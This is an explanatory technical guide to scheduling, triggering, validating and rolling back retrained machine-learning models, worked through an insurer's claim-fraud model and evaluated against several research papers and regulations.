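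Suppose the insurer starts the year with a newly trained model whose error rate is 10% in the first month and rises by 1 percentage point a month. The table shows the cost of evenly spaced retrainings, counting only errors above the 10% rate.

| Retrainings | Cost of retraining (euros) | Cost of extra errors (euros) | Total (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 99,000 | 99,000 |
| 1 | 20,000 | 45,000 | 65,000 |
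| 2 | 40,000 | 27,000 | 67,000 |
| 3 | 60,000 | 18,000 | 78,000 |
| 11 | 220,000 | 0 | 220,000 |

For a steady rise of d per period, the best interval is about √(2α/d) periods, which here is √(2 × 0.133/0.01) ≈ 5.2 months. Because of the square root, an operator whose retraining costs four times as much should retrain half as often. The total changes little near its minimum, so a rough estimate of α is usually good enough.

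Regol and colleagues prove an upper limit on the number of retrainings in the best schedule, r*:

r* ≤ T − √(α/L)

L is the largest difference in error rate, in any period, between two models trained one period apart. In the example, the insurer has 11 chances to retrain and L is 0.01, so the limit is 11 − √13.3 = 7.3. The best schedule retrains only once, so the limit is not much help. On the artificial dataset Gauss, the limit ruled out retraining only when α was above 0.96, while the best schedule stopped retraining at about 0.5.

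The limit given by the published formula also seems to be one too low. Suppose one period remains, α is 0.01, and retraining would cut the error rate from 14% to 11%. Retraining is clearly worthwhile, but the formula gives a limit of 1 − √(0.01/0.03) = 0.42, which rules it out. Replacing T with T + 1 corrects this.

### Estimating how stale a model is

The total cost depends on future error rates, which nobody knows when deciding whether to retrain. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) describes CARA (cost-aware retraining algorithm), which estimates how badly the current model is doing on the newest cases. For each new claim, CARA averages the model's errors on recent claims with known outcomes, giving more weight to similar ones. It then subtracts the same weighted average computed on the model's training data. The sum of these differences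 over all new claims is the staleness cost. The subtraction is meant to avoid retraining when the new claims are just harder to predict, since a new model would make more errors on them too.

The weighting helps when the change affects cases that no longer arrive. Suppose the windscreen fraud shows up in last month's outcomes, but the insurer has just stopped covering windscreens. A detector that monitors errors would raise an alarm, but the staleness cost would stay low because none of the new claims resemble those the model gets wrong.

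CARA has three versions. One retrains when the current staleness cost passes a threshold, another when the total staleness cost since the last retraining passes a threshold, and the third at a fixed interval. Each uses historical data to find the threshold or interval that would have given the lowest total cost.

Mahadevan and Mathioudakis compared CARA with ADWIN and DDM, two of the error detectors described earlier, and with an "oracle" that computes the best schedule afterwards from the complete data. The table shows averages over a range of retraining costs, and its CARA results are for the first version of the algorithm.

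| Data | Method | Cost above the oracle's | Accuracy | Retrainings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | CARA | 8% | 68% | 2.4 |
| Electricity prices | ADWIN | 286% | 72% | 20.0 |
| Electricity prices | DDM | 157% | 73% | 11.6 |
| Electricity prices | Never retrain | 17% | 64% | 0 |
| Flight delays | CARA | 6% | 60% | 27.7 |
| Flight delays | ADWIN | 86% | 62% | 24.0 |
| Flight delays | DDM | 100% | 60% | 10.6 |
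| Flight delays | Never retrain | 141% | 54% | 0 |
| Forest types | CARA | 26% | 66% | 16.6 |
| Forest types | ADWIN | 74% | 80% | 43.2 |
| Forest types | DDM | 57% | 76% | 26.0 |
| Forest types | Never retrain | 189% | 53% | 0 |

The CARA paper reports that CARA was more accurate than the detectors and retrained less often. That may hold when the retraining cost is low, but these averages don't support it. ADWIN was more accurate than CARA on all three datasets, and on flight delays CARA retrained more often than either detector. CARA's advantage is its lower total cost, but this comparison is biased towards CARA because the total uses CARA's own estimate of staleness instead of the errors the models made.

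The electricity results show that a detector that ignores costs can be worse than no detector. Never retraining cost 17% more than the best schedule, while ADWIN's 20 retrainings raised its cost to nearly four times that of the best schedule.

### Forecasting the next model's errors

Regol and colleagues' Uncertainty-Performance Forecaster (UPF) predicts the error rates of models that haven't been trained yet. For the insurer, it would work as follows.

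1. Take the models trained in past months and measure their error rates on later months' claims. The main experiments started with 21 such measurements.
2. Fit a linear regression that predicts the error rate from the month of training, the month of use, the time between them and the latest change in the average inputs.
3. Turn each prediction into a range of plausible error rates.
4. Simulate the total cost for the rest of the period, once with a retraining now and once without. Later decisions in the simulation follow the same rule.
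5. Compare the 95th percentiles of the two costs, and retrain if that gives the lower one. Next month, add the new results and repeat.

The 95th percentile represents a bad outcome for each choice. Using it instead of the median lowered costs on five of six datasets.

The table shows results for a model that predicts whether electricity prices in New South Wales will rise or fall, with eight chances to retrain. Costs are in units of eN.

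| Method | Retrainings, α = 0.1 | Accuracy | Cost | Retrainings, α = 0.9 | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 1.0 | 70% | 2.47 | 1.0 | 70% | 3.27 |
| CARA | 0.3 | 66% | 2.73 | 0 | 65% | 2.78 |
| UPF | 2.5 | 75% | 2.24 | 0.1 | 68% | 2.69 |
| Oracle | 5.6 | 83% | 1.93 | 0 | 66% | 2.68 |

ADWIN doesn't account for the cost of retraining, so it retrained once on average in both cases, too rarely when retraining was cheap and too often when it was expensive. At α = 0.1, close to the insurer's 0.133, UPF did best of the practical methods and closed about two fifths of the gap between ADWIN and the oracle, but it retrained less than half as often as the oracle.

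The results at α = 0.9 are less informative. Neither CARA nor the oracle ever retrained, so they should have had the same accuracy and cost. The difference of 0.10 between them must come from something other than their retraining decisions, perhaps different random samples of the data. UPF's lead over CARA is only 0.09, so it isn't good evidence that UPF makes better decisions.

Over a range of retraining costs, UPF had the lowest average cost on six of seven datasets, though on one of those six it barely beat CARA (0.1293 against 0.1294). Regol and colleagues left out the subtraction in CARA's staleness cost, which may have put CARA at a disadvantage.

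An insurer will rarely know α exactly. In a test on game reviews, UPF's total cost rose by more than 1% only when the estimate of α was far off, and overestimates were worse than underestimates. But most methods had similar total costs on this dataset, so it was an easy test.

Anyone using the method should take the definition of α from the research paper, not from Cash App's summary, *When to Retrain a Machine Learning Model*. Several of the researchers work at Cash App, a payment service, but its summary describes α as the dollar value of a percentage point of accuracy. In the formula, a higher α means that retraining is more expensive relative to errors, so an operator who entered the value of accuracy would retrain less often as accuracy became more valuable.

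### Schedules and triggers with a fixed budget

Some teams can retrain a model only a fixed number of times. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared simple policies under such a limit in 3,933 simulated runs. The main data were artificial streams of 10,000 cases in which the relation between inputs and outcomes changed halfway through. The change was abrupt, gradual over 1,000 cases, or recurring, switching back and forth every 1,000 cases. In the main runs, the limit was 5, 10 or 20 retrainings, and a new model took effect 11, 105 or 520 cases after its retraining began.

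One policy spread the retrainings evenly, another retrained when the error rate over the last 200 cases passed 27%, and a third retrained when ADWIN detected a change in the errors. The table shows accuracy after the change for a model that is not updated between retrainings.

| Policy | Abrupt | Gradual | Recurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
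| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

After an abrupt change, the schedule beat the error threshold by 8.6 points and ADWIN by 9.0 (calculated before rounding). After a gradual change, it beat them by 9.8 and 16.0 points, respectively. When changes recurred, the error threshold did better than the schedule because it tended to retrain soon after each change, but the difference was not statistically significant.

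The error threshold failed because it triggered retraining too early. With the shortest delay, it had used its whole budget before the change came. The threshold was probably too low, although Dasari sees this as a general weakness of such triggers. The normal error rate was 23.8%, with a standard error of about 3 points over 200 cases. A threshold of 27% is only about one standard error above normal, so roughly one window in seven would exceed it even without a change.

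This policy's accuracy after an abrupt change rose from 49.3% to 71.7%, slightly above the schedule's, when new models took 520 cases to arrive instead of 11. No retraining could start while another was in progress, so the longer delay kept the policy from wasting its budget on false alarms. A minimum gap between retrainings might therefore remove much of the schedule's advantage.

ADWIN had the opposite problem and used only 30% of its budget when the change was gradual. The settings suggest that its window held at most 500 outcomes. If so, by the formula given earlier, ADWIN needs a difference of about 23 points between the two halves of the window to detect a change. An abrupt change raised the frozen model's error rate by about 27 points, just enough to be detected. During a gradual change, the two halves would differ by only about 7 points.

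Delays can also leave part of a schedule's retraining budget unused. With 20 retrainings in 10,000 cases, one is due every 500 cases. If each takes 520 cases to finish, every second one comes due while the previous one is still in progress, so the policy skips it and completes only about 10. An insurer that plans to retrain weekly but needs eight days to train and check a model will likewise get a new model only every two weeks.

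### A model that keeps learning

The choice of retraining policy made little difference when the model also learned from every outcome as it arrived. In the artificial streams, accuracy after the change was 77.1% with the schedule, 77.2% with either trigger and 77.4% with no retraining, because the model had largely adapted by the time any retraining could take effect. In a stream of loan applications, retraining on a schedule lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 70.2%, because each new model was trained on a small sample of recent cases and lost what the old one had learned.

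This result depends on outcomes being available immediately. The insurer's model would learn from claims that were already 30 days old, or from 20 audits a day. Dasari also used a simple linear model, for which small updates and full retraining produce much the same model. A large neural network might behave differently.

### Retraining when nothing is wrong

Dasari also considered a dataset of about 590,000 transactions, 3.5% of them fraudulent. Between the first and second halves of the data, 190 of the 428 features shifted (p < 0.001), but performance did not consistently fall. An insurer that retrained whenever its inputs shifted would have paid for a new model it didn't need. Monitoring errors with ADWIN didn't solve the problem either, because in 51 of 54 trial configurations it used the whole budget on false alarms before the change.

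Dasari then left this dataset out of the comparison because the shift did not reliably cause harm. Leaving it out makes sense for a study of recovery, but it favours the schedule, whose retrainings would all have been wasted on these data. The fixed budget also favours the schedule, since the comparison doesn't count unused retrainings as savings. ADWIN retrained less often, which lowered its accuracy in these experiments but could have saved money if retraining were priced as in Regol and colleagues' formula.

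The schedule also had the highest average accuracy on two real data streams, one of network traffic and one of loans, but Dasari added artificial changes to both and used only three versions of each. A frozen model's accuracy on the network traffic fell to 28.7%, worse than guessing on a yes-or-no task, so the changes were far more severe than those behind the insurer's 4-point loss. The study is also a single-author preprint. It is good evidence against poorly tuned triggers, but weaker evidence against triggers in general.

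### Quarterly or half-yearly

In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) compared a model that was never retrained with versions retrained every quarter or every half-year. They trained the initial model on 133,814 emergency visits from 2016 and 2017 to a Perth hospital that treats adults and children, then tested on 455,496 visits from the next six years. Each retraining used all the data so far.

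| Version | AUROC | Average daily bed error | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrained | 0.875 | 7.42 | 0.047 |
| Half-yearly | 0.893 | 4.02 | 0.026 |
| Quarterly | 0.892 | 4.48 | 0.028 |

Retraining clearly helped, but retraining every three months instead of every six did not help further. To isolate the effect of the extra retrainings, Williams and colleagues compared two pairs of quarters. Both versions had trained on the same data before the first and third quarters of each year, but only the quarterly version had retrained before the second and fourth. The difference in bed error between the versions was about the same in both pairs, so the table's gap of about half a bed probably comes from randomness in training. (The study's abstract swaps the two versions' bed errors.)

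In the earlier paediatric study, bed error was lowest at intervals of two months or less, but the newer study didn't test intervals that short.

Bed error kept rising even with retraining. Each new model was trained on every visit since 2016, so recent visits made up only a small part of its training data. The choice of training data may therefore matter as much as when to retrain.

A trigger based on inputs would have been of little use at this hospital. The population stability index for patients' main complaints was above the usual threshold of 0.25 in all but one of the 24 quarters, including at least three of the four quarters of 2018, when the unchanged model still performed about as well as the retrained ones.

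### Schedule, trigger or both

A steady decline in performance is a reason to retrain on a schedule. The insurer can estimate the rate of decline from past models and use it to set the interval, whereas a detector might take months to detect a slow change. A schedule is also safer when outcomes are scarce or retraining is cheap.

A trigger suits rare, abrupt changes better than a schedule, as long as it seldom raises false alarms. Suppose one change a year, on an unpredictable date, raises the insurer's error rate by 3 points until it retrains. With a schedule, the insurer waits half an interval on average between the change and the next retraining. The cheapest interval is about 312 days, which costs 46,800 euros a year, half for retraining and half for errors. A trigger that raises the alarm after 40 days costs 26,000 euros a year, 20,000 for retraining and 6,000 for errors. But each false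 alarm that leads to a retraining adds 20,000 euros, so one a year would cancel nearly all of the savings.

The insurer can avoid most of that cost by investigating each alarm before deciding whether to retrain. This favours combining an alarm on the error rate, a diagnosis before any retraining, a minimum gap between retrainings, and a deadline for the next one in case a slow decline goes unnoticed. If a confirmed loss is too small to justify the cost of a new model, the insurer should keep the old one.

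Dasari leaves such combinations to future work, and none of these studies tested outcomes that arrive a month late. Before relying on a combination, the insurer should replay several years of its own claims, releasing each outcome 30 days late, and compare the total costs.

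## Checking a retrained model before it replaces the old one

A newly trained model can be worse than the one it is meant to replace. It may have learned from too few examples, faulty records, or outcomes that the old model's decisions altered. The usual checks test the new model on old data first and on live decisions last. It is less clear how well these checks work, particularly in medicine. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* notes that retraining is standard practice in industry but much less explored in medical AI.

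### Checks before release

The insurer starts by choosing which claims to train on. Suppose it has 30 days of outcomes from after the windscreen fraud began and adds them to a year of older claims. Only 1,200 of the 19,750 windscreen claims in the combined data, or 6%, are fraudulent, so the new model would still pass every windscreen claim. If every claim counts equally, the insurer would need about 608 days of new outcomes before most windscreen claims in the training data were fraudulent.

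Training only on the new claims solves this immediately, because 80% of the recent windscreen claims are fraudulent. But it leaves 30,000 claims instead of 395,000 for learning everything else. Giving recent claims more weight is a compromise. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) starts the training window at the estimated date of the change. Lengthening the window from 2,700 to 4,000 cases improved results on average across four data streams but made them much worse across two streams of insect-sensor readings, where the longer window included further changes.

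The next step is to test the new model on claims that arrived after its training data, to see whether it has learned the change, and on older claims, to see what it has forgotten. For example, a model trained on claims from April to September may have had no burst pipes in its training data. Further training can also make an existing model less robust, as the next section explains. The insurer also needs separate results for each important group, since the average can improve even when results on home claims get worse.

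Old outcomes are useful only if they are still defined the same way. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, a review of trial designs, gives the example of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. International guidelines redefined sepsis in 2016, and models trained on the old definition performed erratically against the new one. The review also notes that a clinical trial often takes a year or more, so hospitals may have replaced the model by the time the results arrive.

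The insurer then runs the new model in shadow while the old one stays in use, much like the silent trials at the Toronto hospital. Shadow running catches faults that stored data can hide, such as a field that is complete in the archive but arrives too late for live scoring. It also shows how the investigators' workload would change. If the new model flags all 50 windscreen claims, they will get 230 claims a day instead of 180.

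Shadow running also makes audits far more efficient, because only the claims on which the models disagree show which one is better. If the new model alone is right on a of these claims and the old model alone on b, McNemar's test uses

z = (a − b)/√(a + b)

Suppose the models differ only on windscreen claims, and the auditors spend one day checking 20 of the disagreements. They can expect to find the new model right on about 16 and the old one on 4, which gives z = 2.7. If the models were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the new one would occur about 0.6% of the time. With randomly chosen claims, telling 89% accuracy from 86% takes about 770 outcomes, or 39 days of audits. The random audits should resume the next day, since checking disagreements doesn't measure overall accuracy.

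### Release, rollback and a new reference

Next, the new model decides a small, randomly chosen share of claims. This is called a canary release, and it limits the damage from a bad model. For example, if there are 1,000 claims a day and the new model would make 60 more errors than the old one on all of them, giving it a fifth of the claims means about 12 extra errors a day. A canary release is also the first check that shows how people respond to the new decisions, for example whether investigators keep up with the extra flags.

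If the new model does well, the insurer promotes it to handle all claims. If not, the insurer rolls back to the old model, which requires having kept that model, its threshold and the software that prepares its inputs. Rolling back isn't always safe. After the windscreen fraud, for example, it restores a model that passes 40 false bills a day.

After promotion, the monitor needs new reference data for inputs and scores. Otherwise the rise from 180 flags to 230 will cause an alarm on the first day. The insurer should first check that the new reference period contains no data fault, because the monitor would treat any fault as normal.

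The accuracy floor should stay the same across retrainings. If the insurer allows a 3-point loss but resets the baseline each time, accuracy could fall from 90% to 88%, 86% and 84% over three retrainings without breaking the rule.

### A test of retraining, alerts and rollback

Sadeghian and colleagues turned these steps into a set of automatic rules called RAR (retrain–alert–rollback). The system is always in one of five states:

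- Normal service. It retrains only if a detector has signalled a change, outcomes are available for at least 70% of the training window, and accuracy has fallen by at least 5 points. If there are signs of trouble but these conditions don't hold, it alerts a person and keeps the old model.
- Small release. The new model handles 20% of cases until 300 of them have outcomes.
- Full trial. The new model handles every case until 600 have outcomes, while the old one runs in shadow. Promotion requires z ≥ 1.
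- Hold after a poor model. The system has rolled back and can't retrain for a set time, unless accuracy falls much further.
- Hold after bad data. The system has rolled back and can't retrain until the inputs look normal again or a longer time limit expires.

During either stage of release, the new model is rolled back if it is clearly less accurate than the old one. At the end of each stage, it is also rolled back if it does worse than always predicting the most common outcome. Disagreement with the old model alone does not trigger a rollback, because a good new model should disagree with the old one after a real change. A better sign of a broken model is that it gives every case the same answer while the old model's answers vary.

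The study compared RAR with six other policies on 13 data streams, eight public and five made by adding artificial changes to public data. Each policy's score was its number of correct predictions minus the costs of retraining, alerts and rollbacks. The cost ratio ρ is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of one error.

RAR sometimes did worse than the simpler policies, although Sadeghian and colleagues had expected it to do at least as well everywhere. On every stream at ρ = 1, a policy that retrained at fixed intervals or one that retrained whenever ADWIN raised an alarm had or tied for the best average score. Removing RAR's staged release, which also made rollback impossible, improved the score on 11 of the 13 streams. The table shows seven of them.

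| Stream | Retrainings with staged release | Retrainings without it | Score gained by removing it, per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | 4 | 9 | 36 |
| Flight delays | 20 | 24 | 33 |
| Insect sensors, abrupt changes | 7 | 11 | 33 |
| Forest types | 61 | 99 | 25 |
| Weather | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Poker hands | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weather, artificial recurring change | 3 | 3 | −16 |

The rules for promotion probably explain much of this. Suppose a new model is 1 percentage point more accurate than the old one and they disagree on a fifth of cases. Over 600 cases, the expected value of z is only 0.55, so the new model would reach the threshold of 1 about a third of the time, and the system would discard it the rest of the time. The 600 cases may also not represent the thousands that follow.

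Setting ρ = 1 weights a retraining no more heavily than a single error, which is unrealistically low, and the study's other two settings, 0.1 and 0.5, are lower still. On the forest data, the staged version trained 38 fewer models, so it would do better overall if each retraining counted as roughly 370 errors or more. On four streams, RAR beat fixed-interval retraining, retraining on every alarm and never retraining, but only within a range of ρ that began between 41 and 237 and ended between 961 and 1,984, depending on the stream.

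For the insurer, ρ is 20,000/5 = 4,000, above all four ranges. If an error cost 50 euros instead of 5, ρ would be 400, inside all of them. But the insurer can't base its decision on these ranges, because they depend on how often each stream changed and how much a new model could improve on the old one.

Long label delays are another obstacle. RAR tended to do better where changes were far enough apart for it to finish a cycle of retraining and release. However, this could be tested on only seven streams, and one of the favourable results reversed with a different type of model. The insurer's cycle would include the 30-day wait three times. If the insurer trained on 30 days of claims from after the change, it would have all their outcomes on day 60. The small release would take another 31.5 days and the full trial 30.6, for a total of about 122 days. Auditing disagreements could shorten each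 stage to a few days.

### What the average score leaves out

The score gives every error the same weight, whichever customers it affects, so missing a false bill for 200 euros counts as much as missing one for 20,000. Averages over many runs also hide variation, which matters because an insurer releases each model only once. On a stream with faulty data followed by a real change, RAR's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.03 points across 30 runs. The standard deviation was 1.84 points for a version that kept the staged release but lacked the alerts, the typed holds and the stricter conditions for retraining.

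RAR also did fewer unnecessary retrainings. Before the artificial changes began, it retrained between an eighth and a third as often as the policy that retrained after every ADWIN alarm. Some of those early retrainings may have been useful, since the original streams had changes of their own.

But the study gives little evidence that staged release prevents severe failures. Adding it to alarm-triggered retraining reduced the largest temporary fall in accuracy on only 6 of 13 streams. On a stream with data faults too subtle for the input checks, RAR rolled back but still made about 48 more errors per 1,000 cases than alarm-triggered retraining. A later experiment was more favourable, with 67.0% accuracy when a hold ended as soon as the data looked normal, compared with 62.5% for a fixed waiting period. Sadeghian and colleagues built that experiment's stream to create the problem, so the result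 shows only that the mechanism can work.

The insurer would probably do best with a brief staged release and a promotion rule that requires little evidence for a small improvement. While the new model handles only a fifth of claims, the insurer forgoes 120 of the 150 euros a day it would gain from full deployment. At that rate, waiting 31.5 days for ordinary outcomes would cost about 3,800 euros, and waiting three days for audited disagreements would cost 360.

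### When a prediction changes the outcome

So far, we have treated the insurer's 30-day outcomes as the truth. Now suppose the insurer asks for receipts from everyone whose claim the model flags. Of the 140 fraudsters flagged each day, 70 withdraw their claims, and the insurer records those claims as "no fraud found".

The model is as accurate as before, and it has stopped 70 false claims a day for only the cost of sending letters. But the records now show 70 frauds among the 180 flagged claims, so 110 flags look like false positives instead of 40. Recorded accuracy falls from 90% to 83%, below the insurer's floor of 87%, and the monitor raises an alarm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) makes the same point about medicine, where a fall in a model's measured ability to separate high-risk from low-risk patients may be a sign that using it helps.

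Retraining on these records would make the model worse. Take a kind of claim that is fraudulent 80% of the time. If half of the fraudsters withdraw, the records show a fraud rate of 40%, and a new model trained on them passes these claims. The insurer then sends no letters, the fraudsters stop withdrawing, and the recorded rate returns to 80%. The next retrained model flags the claims again, and the cycle repeats. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) describes the general problem that keeping a model up to date requires recent data, but actions based on the old model's scores have already altered those data.

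Feedback can also make a model look better than it is. If the insurer refused every flagged claim and recorded each customer who gave up as a fraudster, the 40 honest customers the model wrongly flags each day could disappear from the error count, which would raise recorded accuracy to 94%.

The remedy is to collect some outcomes that the model hasn't influenced. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that updating a medical model safely requires current data on care given without it. A hold-out set provides this by leaving some patients without a risk score, which is hard to justify if the score would help them. The insurer can collect such outcomes more easily by having its auditors check their 20 random claims before anyone sends a letter.

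### Simulations of repeated retraining

Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated this kind of feedback with 130,000 intensive-care admissions at two US health systems. Their predictions led to simulated treatment, which changed the outcomes available for training later models. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) summarises three scenarios:

- After one retraining, a model that predicts death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, the share of patients without the outcome that it correctly leaves unflagged.
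- A new model for predicting death lost 8% to 15% when a model for kidney injury was already in use.
- When both models started at the same time, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

The specificity losses are for models set to catch 90% of true cases, so they mean more false alarms. The insurer's model passes 95% of honest claims. Even a 9% loss would raise the number of honest customers it flags from 40 a day to about 110.

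A simulation must assume how often staff act on a prediction and how well the treatment works, so real losses could be smaller or larger. Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that worked in every case, according to HealthDay (2023), and they advise developers to simulate their updating plan at each site. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* explains that they also want hospitals to record which patients' care a prediction has affected. The insurer could also record the model version, the score and any action taken on each claim, so that it can recognise altered outcomes before the next retraining.

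### Monitoring patients whom the model has not affected

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, ask whether a hospital can monitor a model using only untreated patients, because treatment can alter the outcomes of the others. The error rate among untreated patients can be misleading, because doctors tend to treat patients with high predicted risks.

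The same thing can happen at the insurer. Suppose it monitors only the 820 passed claims. Of these, 60 are fraudulent, so the error rate is 7.3%. Investigators then start examining the 120 passed claims with scores around 30%, which include 36 of the frauds. The error rate on the remaining 700 claims falls to 3.4%, although the model hasn't changed. But among the remaining claims with a score of 10%, about 10% are still fraudulent. Feng and colleagues therefore monitor calibration, with a form of CUSUM, instead of the error rate.

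They show that this is valid under either of two conditions. The first is that, among patients with the same score and other recorded details, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would have happened without treatment. The second allows doctors to use unrecorded information, as long as the resulting bias stays constant over time. When the simulated doctors changed how they used such information just as the model got worse, the chance of detecting the problem fell by as much as 30%.

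Retraining also delays alarms. In a simulation with a large change, continual retraining delayed the median alarm by 80 observations. With a smaller change, fewer than half of the runs raised an alarm, because retraining often restored calibration before enough evidence had accumulated. The absence of an alarm may therefore mean that the model has recovered, but an operator who relies only on alarms won't learn that anything changed. Feng and colleagues also require separate data for retraining and monitoring, which slows both.

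Heavy reliance on the model can hide its failures. When the simulated doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, few high-risk patients remained to monitor. A change that mainly affected these patients then took much longer to detect.

Feng and colleagues also applied the method to a model that predicts nausea after surgery, using data from 2,434 patients. The monitor raised an alarm in late 2020 for a version that was never retrained, and its chart suggested that the change began in May. It raised no alarm for a version retrained every 10 observations, but this is weaker evidence for retraining than it seems. Only 60% of the patients were available for monitoring that version, so collecting the baseline took until October 2020, and the baseline included several months of the change.

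### Poisoned training data

Someone can also corrupt the next model by supplying data for it, which is called data poisoning. Suppose a ring of garages knows that the insurer retrains on recent claims. For a month, the garages submit honest bills that all carry the same rare repair code. Auditors find nothing wrong because the recorded outcomes are correct. The new model learns to treat the code as a sign of honesty, and the garages then put the code on false bills.

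Tests on past claims can't reveal this, because no past claim combines the code with fraud. A short training window makes the attack easier, because 300 such bills are 1% of a month's claims but less than 0.1% of the 395,000 claims from 13 months. If an insurer retrains whenever its inputs shift, the garages could also influence when it retrains by submitting many unusual claims.

The insurer can limit how much weight any one garage has in the training data, record the source of every claim, and check which kinds of claim the old model flagged but the new one passes. These measures make an attack harder but don't rule it out, so random audits have to continue after release. If an audit uncovers an attack, the insurer can return to a model trained before the attack began.

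### What the rules require

US law lets medical device makers get some updates approved in advance. Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) this power in December 2022, and the agency published its final guidance for AI in December 2024. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan that describes the planned changes, sets out a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the protocol and the updated model passes the tests. The plan is optional, but without one, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness generally needs a new FDA review.

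Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy throughout their life and, where appropriate, measures against data poisoning. If a system keeps learning after release, its developer must reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence its future inputs. This requirement applies more clearly to a model that updates itself than to one that engineers retrain twice a year.

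Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance after release. Under Article 43, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, which is a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial, much as under the FDA's plans.

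These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The insurer's model probably isn't high-risk, because the Act's list covers pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance but not fraud checks on car and home claims.

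## What alarms reveal about robustness, resilience and generalisation

The same fall in accuracy can have different causes, which need different remedies. If the insurer's monitor confirms that measured accuracy has fallen from 90% to 86%, the model may never have been 90% accurate, it may perform poorly under a new condition, or fraud may have become harder for any model to recognise.

### Old and new models on old and new claims

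A validation result can overstate a model's accuracy from the start. For example, the insurer may have tried hundreds of settings and kept the one that scored highest on the validation claims, where its score was partly luck. Accuracy would then be 86% from the first day of use. This is poor generalisation, and it would occur even if the claims never changed.

To tell the explanations apart, the insurer can test the old model and a newly trained one on both old and new claims. The old claims should come from the training period, but nobody should have used them to train a model or choose its settings. For the windscreen fraud, the results would be:

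| | Unused old claims | New claims |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 90% | 86% |
| New model | 85% | 89% |

The old model really is 90% accurate on old claims, so poor generalisation didn't cause the 4-point drop. On new claims, the new model is 3 points more accurate than the old one because it flags all 50 windscreen claims a day. The old model lacked robustness to this fraud, and retraining can recover those 3 points. The last point is lost because the task has become harder, as the recorded fields don't separate honest windscreen claims from false ones.

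The table also shows that the new model's accuracy would be 85% if the fraud stopped. All 50 windscreen claims would be honest again, but the model would flag every one.

Other causes give different results. If the old model scored 86% on the unused old claims, the 90% was an overestimate. After the takeover of the rival's home policies, both models might score 90% on old claims and 86% on new ones, because home claims are harder to judge from the form. Strictly speaking, the old model isn't robust to the takeover either, since its accuracy fell, but retraining wouldn't help.

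The comparison is fair only if both models had similar amounts of training data. A model trained on one month of new claims may do badly only because a month provides too little data. The insurer can check this by training another model on one month of old claims. If a new model trained on enough data still does no better, this shows only that this method fails with these fields.

Human performance is another benchmark. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and ImageNetV2 is a newer test set that researchers collected in much the same way. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 78 standard models on both sets, and all were less accurate on the newer one. People do about equally well on both, so the newer photographs don't seem to be harder in themselves. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026)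 found that on distorted images, by contrast, models' accuracy broadly followed people's as the distortion increased.

The insurer could ask investigators to judge old and new claims from the forms alone, but people can have the same blind spots as a model. Investigators would probably miss the false windscreen bills too, even though retraining the model recovers most of the loss.

### Accuracy on the line

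Another way to judge a fall in accuracy is to ask whether similar models would have fallen as far. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and compared their accuracy on familiar and shifted data. On many datasets, a model's accuracy on familiar data almost completely predicted its accuracy on shifted data. The table gives R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that a straight line explains.

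| Training data | Shifted data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | A re-collected set (CIFAR-10.2) | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

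The lines are straight only after a probit transformation, which replaces each accuracy with the point on the standard normal curve that has that share of the curve below it. For 90% this is 1.28. Miller and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model in which the inputs of each class follow a bell curve. If a shift multiplies the distance between the two classes by α and the spread within each by γ, then for every linear classifier

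probit(new accuracy) = (α/γ) × probit(old accuracy)

If the classes stay the same distance apart but the spread grows by half, every transformed accuracy falls to two thirds of its old value. A model with 95% accuracy falls to 86%, one with 90% to 80%, and one with 80% to 71%.

Taori and colleagues use such a line as the baseline for *effective robustness*:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on the old data, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted data, and β gives the shifted accuracy that the line predicts from acc₁. If a model with 90% accuracy on old data scores 84% on new data, where the line predicts 80%, its effective robustness is 4 points, even though its accuracy fell by 6 points.

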